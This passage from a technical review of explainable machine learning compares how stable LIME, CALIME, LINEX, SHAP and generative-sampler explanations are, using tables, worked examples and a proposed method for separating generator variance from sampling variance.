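| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Covertype | 54 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Adult | 14 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
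| Car evaluation | 6 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

CALIME's best result, on car evaluation, is less impressive than it looks. Any two sets of five columns out of six share at least four, so the index can't fall below 0.67 there.

Nobody seems to have tested why the two papers disagree, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

The measures could account for much of it, since one depends on the size of the coefficients and the other on their ranking. Suppose two applicants are one unit apart, and the coefficients for income and loan size change from (0.05, 0.04) to (0.04, 0.05). The Lipschitz ratio is only 0.014, but the top-ranked column changes. If they change from (0.80, 0.30) to (0.60, 0.30), the ratio is 0.20 and the ranking stays the same. CALIME could do well on the Lipschitz estimate by producing smaller coefficients. However, two of CALIME's coefficients are clearly larger than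 LIME's for the one banknote that Cinquini and Guidotti show.

The distance between the inputs also differs, since real neighbours in a table with 30 columns can be far apart, while *ABLE* moves the test point only slightly. Such a small change moves few values into another bin, so LIME's default explanation should change little apart from sampling noise. *ABLE* doesn't specify whether both explanations used the same seed. If they didn't, its test mixes the effects of changing the input and changing the seed.

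Categorical columns are a weaker explanation. CALIME isn't designed for them, and most of *ABLE*'s datasets contain some, but CALIME's lowest average was on the breast cancer data, which have none. Cinquini and Guidotti used the same data in their stability test. The black boxes differed between the two studies, and *ABLE*'s included two kinds of neural network designed for tables. But CALIME scored far below LIME on all three networks trained on the breast cancer data.

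The algorithm in the CALIME paper rediscovers the causal graph for every explanation, and CALIME's long running time in *ABLE*'s tests suggests that the software used there did the same. If any part of the discovery or the regressions that follow is random, one run could draw a column independently and the next could calculate it from its causes. This source of variation would disappear if the reference data stayed the same and the procedure were fully deterministic.

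Correlated samples may also lower the Jaccard index. Because CALIME adds no noise to the columns it calculates, its lasso regression may keep one column from a related group and drop the rest. The breast cancer data include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which nearly determine one another. If CALIME selects the radius in one run and the perimeter in the next, the index falls even though the two explanations mean almost the same thing.

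An experiment on the breast cancer data could separate most of these possibilities by applying both measures to the same CALIME explanations, first with one saved graph and then with a graph rediscovered each time. Grouping related features before computing the Jaccard index would show how much of the instability comes from swaps between features in the same group.

### Coefficients that hold across several neighbourhoods

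Another approach is to keep only what several neighbourhoods agree on. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) does this with a method called LINEX. The experiments use two neighbourhoods, both made by resampling rows with replacement from a single base neighbourhood. Each neighbourhood has its own set of coefficients, capped at $\gamma$ in absolute value, and the explanation is the sum of the two sets. LINEX updates one set at a time so that the sum fits that neighbourhood's rows as well as possible, and repeats until the coefficients settle.

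Suppose separate regressions would give income a coefficient of 0.30 in neighbourhood 1 and 0.20 in neighbourhood 2, and the cap is 1. Each update for neighbourhood 1 raises its coefficient to bring the sum up to 0.30, and each update for neighbourhood 2 lowers its coefficient to bring the sum back to 0.20. The first coefficient stops at the cap of 1 and the second settles at −0.80, so the sum is 0.20. If the separate coefficients for age are 0.05 and −0.03, the two end at 1 and −1, which sum to zero.

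Dhurandhar and colleagues proved that, for two neighbourhoods, LINEX returns the smaller coefficient if the signs agree and zero if they don't. The proof assumes a loose enough limit on the total size of the coefficients and independent columns, so it doesn't cover rows from a generator that preserves correlations.

They also introduced a measure of sign consistency. For each column, it takes the difference between the number of positive and negative coefficients, ignoring its sign, divides it by the number of explanations, and then averages over columns. A column that is positive in four explanations and negative in one scores 0.6. The table gives results for the Iris flowers, including LIME and LINEX with rows from MeLIME's realistic sampler:

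| Method | Difference between neighbours' coefficients | Sign consistency | Error on a neighbour's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.319 | 0.646 | 0.132 |
| LIME, averaged over both neighbourhoods | 0.143 | 0.704 | 0.077 |
| LINEX, random rows | 0.044 | 0.802 | 0.052 |
| MeLIME | 0.219 | 0.629 | 0.049 |
| LINEX, MeLIME's rows | 0.024 | 0.744 | 0.029 |

LINEX with random rows was much more consistent than MeLIME, so on these flowers the way of fitting the surrogate affected stability more than the sampler did. The gap between LIME and MeLIME in the first column is within the standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.11. LINEX chooses the smaller coefficient, which automatically reduces the differences in that column. Its lower error in the last column is more convincing, because smaller coefficients don't automatically reduce the error from using one flower's surrogate to predict the black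 box's output for another.

The benefit was much smaller on a survey of medical spending, where the difference between neighbours' coefficients fell from 0.005 to 0.003 and sign consistency hardly changed. Across all datasets and measures, LINEX was better than its competitors in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in five.

Resampling from one base neighbourhood also limits what LINEX can detect. If the effect of income is positive in most of the neighbourhood and negative in one corner, both resampled sets will usually contain that corner and still give income a positive sign. LINEX removes a column when its average effect is close enough to zero for resampling to change the sign. Neighbourhoods drawn from different places or by different generators would be a stricter test.

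### How far LIME and SHAP move when nothing changes

Comparing explanations of two inputs requires a baseline, because the explanation might have changed just as much if only the random seed had changed. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, calls this baseline the *seed-noise floor*. Patel studied how rounding people's ages into a few bins affects explanations of a random forest trained on the Adult census data. Patel first explained the predictions for the same 120 people several times with different seeds, leaving their ages unchanged.

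| Result | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Median change in age's share of the total attribution, new seed | 0.0044 | 0.0009 |
| Median rank correlation between two seeds | 0.944 | 0.997 |
| Median overlap of the top three columns between two seeds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ways of rounding age (out of six) with an effect above the floor | 2 | 6 |

Age's coefficient changed in all six LIME comparisons, but in four of them rerunning LIME changed it at least as much. Without the floor, a reader might have attributed all six changes to the rounding.

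The table doesn't show that SHAP is more stable than LIME with the same number of model evaluations. LIME used 5,000 evaluations per explanation, while SHAP used 60,000 (1,500 combinations of columns, each averaged over 40 real rows). If noise falls with the square root of the number of evaluations, this difference alone would make LIME about 3.5 times as noisy as SHAP, and the observed ratio was about five. If every run used the same 40 rows, SHAP's floor also leaves out the variation from choosing them.

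Patel's results also show how a fixed seed hides variation. When original and rounded ages were compared using the same seed, LIME's rankings had a median correlation of at least 0.986. The median was only 0.944 for identical inputs with different seeds, because those explanations did not share the same random draws. Sharing a seed is a good way to isolate the effect of a change in the input, since much of the sampling noise cancels. But a bank that always uses seed 42 gets the same explanation for an input every time and cannot tell whether a different seed would change which column the explanation names.

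Attributions can also change in size while their ranking stays almost the same. Rounding changed SHAP's value for age by up to 59 times the noise floor, yet the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979. Someone who reads only the top three columns would miss this change, but it would alter the number given to an applicant for how much age counted. LIME's median $R^2$ stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, so monitoring fidelity wouldn't have revealed the change either.

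### Stable and wrong

Patel points out that an explainer that always returned the same coefficients would be perfectly stable. It would have zero variance, a Jaccard index of 1 and a Lipschitz estimate of zero, whatever the black box predicted.

Correct explanations sometimes have to differ between nearby inputs. The black box $f(x) = x^2$ has a slope of $2x$, so the correct slopes at two points one unit apart differ by 2. A perfect explainer therefore has a Lipschitz estimate of 2. An explainer that always returned a slope of 1 would have an estimate of zero but be right only at $x = 0.5$.

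*ABLE*'s breast cancer results show why stability should be considered alongside fidelity. LIME had an average Jaccard index of 0.93 and an $R^2$ of 0.38, while CALIME had 0.29 and 0.89. Each method's $R^2$ is calculated on its own rows, so these figures don't show which explanation is better, but LIME's consistency didn't come from fitting its neighbourhood well. An analyst can also compare explanations of unrelated applicants. If their top columns overlap as much as those of close neighbours, the explainer may be describing the whole table each time.

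### Realistic rows and seed noise in time series

Unrealistic rows could cause instability. Meng (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models*, argues that a classifier's output can jump erratically on inputs unlike its training data. Linear surrogates fitted to different samples of such outputs may then differ a lot. A classifier that generalises well should have smoother output on realistic inputs, so different samples should give similar surrogates.

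Meng compared two versions of LIME on 14 time-series datasets and one of handwritten digits. One version replaced parts of the input with averages, and the other filled them in with a generative model. Meng ran each explanation 20 times and compared the top 1% of features using the Jaccard index. The generative version was more stable on 10 of the 15 datasets for one type of classifier and on 11 for the other. Switching from averages to the generative model raised the index from 0.49 to 0.85 on the digits for the first type, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.30 on a dataset of articulated words.

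Realism may not be the only cause. In a related comparison, Meng found that the generative model's samples also lay closer to the original input, and a smaller region can make the output smoother. Meng also tuned the bandwidths of both versions to maximise the reported stability score. The results suggest that a similar effect is possible in tables, but they don't show it. Columns in a table have no order in time, and a realistic sampler can make correlated columns harder to separate.

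### Separating the generator from the sample

Meng trained the generative model once per dataset, so the 20 runs measure only the variation from drawing new samples from the same model. Cinquini and Guidotti report no stability result for the CTGAN sampler they compared with CALIME. No published study seems to have retrained a tabular generator several times and measured how the surrogate's coefficients change. The change could be large, because CTGAN starts each training run from new random weights.

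Measuring it requires several generators and several samples from each:

1. Fix the black box, the test points, the surrogate, its penalty and the bandwidth.
2. Train $G$ generators on the same rows with different seeds.
3. Draw $R$ neighbourhoods from each generator, with a new seed every time, and fit a surrogate to each.
4. For every coefficient, separate the variation within generators from the variation between them.

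Let $\beta_{gr}$ be a coefficient from sample $r$ of generator $g$, $\bar\beta_g$ the average for that generator and $\bar\beta$ the overall average. The two variances are

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{G(R-1)}\sum_{g,r}(\beta_{gr}-\bar\beta_g)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{generator}} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_g(\bar\beta_g-\bar\beta)^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{sample}}}{R}$$

The subtraction is needed because sampling noise alone would make the generators' averages differ slightly. If the result is negative, the analyst treats it as zero.

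Here is an invented example for the income coefficient:

| Generator | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The sampling variance is 0.0001 and the generator variance is 0.0015. An analyst who trained only generator A and tried new seeds would report a standard deviation of 0.01, while one who also retrained the generator would report 0.04. Drawing more rows reduces only the sampling variance, so in this example it would remove at most 6% of the total. Averaging the explanations from several generators reduces both variances.

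Four generators are too few to estimate the standard deviation between generators precisely. If generator effects are normally distributed and there is little sampling noise, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With 20 generators, the range narrows to 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate.

Training the generators on resampled rows as well would show how much the explanation depends on which customers are in the table. To compare nearby inputs, the analyst can explain both applicants with the same generator and seed, then repeat this for each generator. The difference between the two explanations can be attributed to the inputs if it is consistent across generators and exceeds the noise floor.

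The number of generators to train depends on how many applicants can share one. Ten generators trained on the whole table can be used for every applicant, but LMTE would need ten new CTGANs for each applicant, or 1,000 for 100 applicants. However, if a shared generator learns a false relationship between income and age, it can distort every applicant's explanation in a similar way, and averaging over more applicants won't remove the error.
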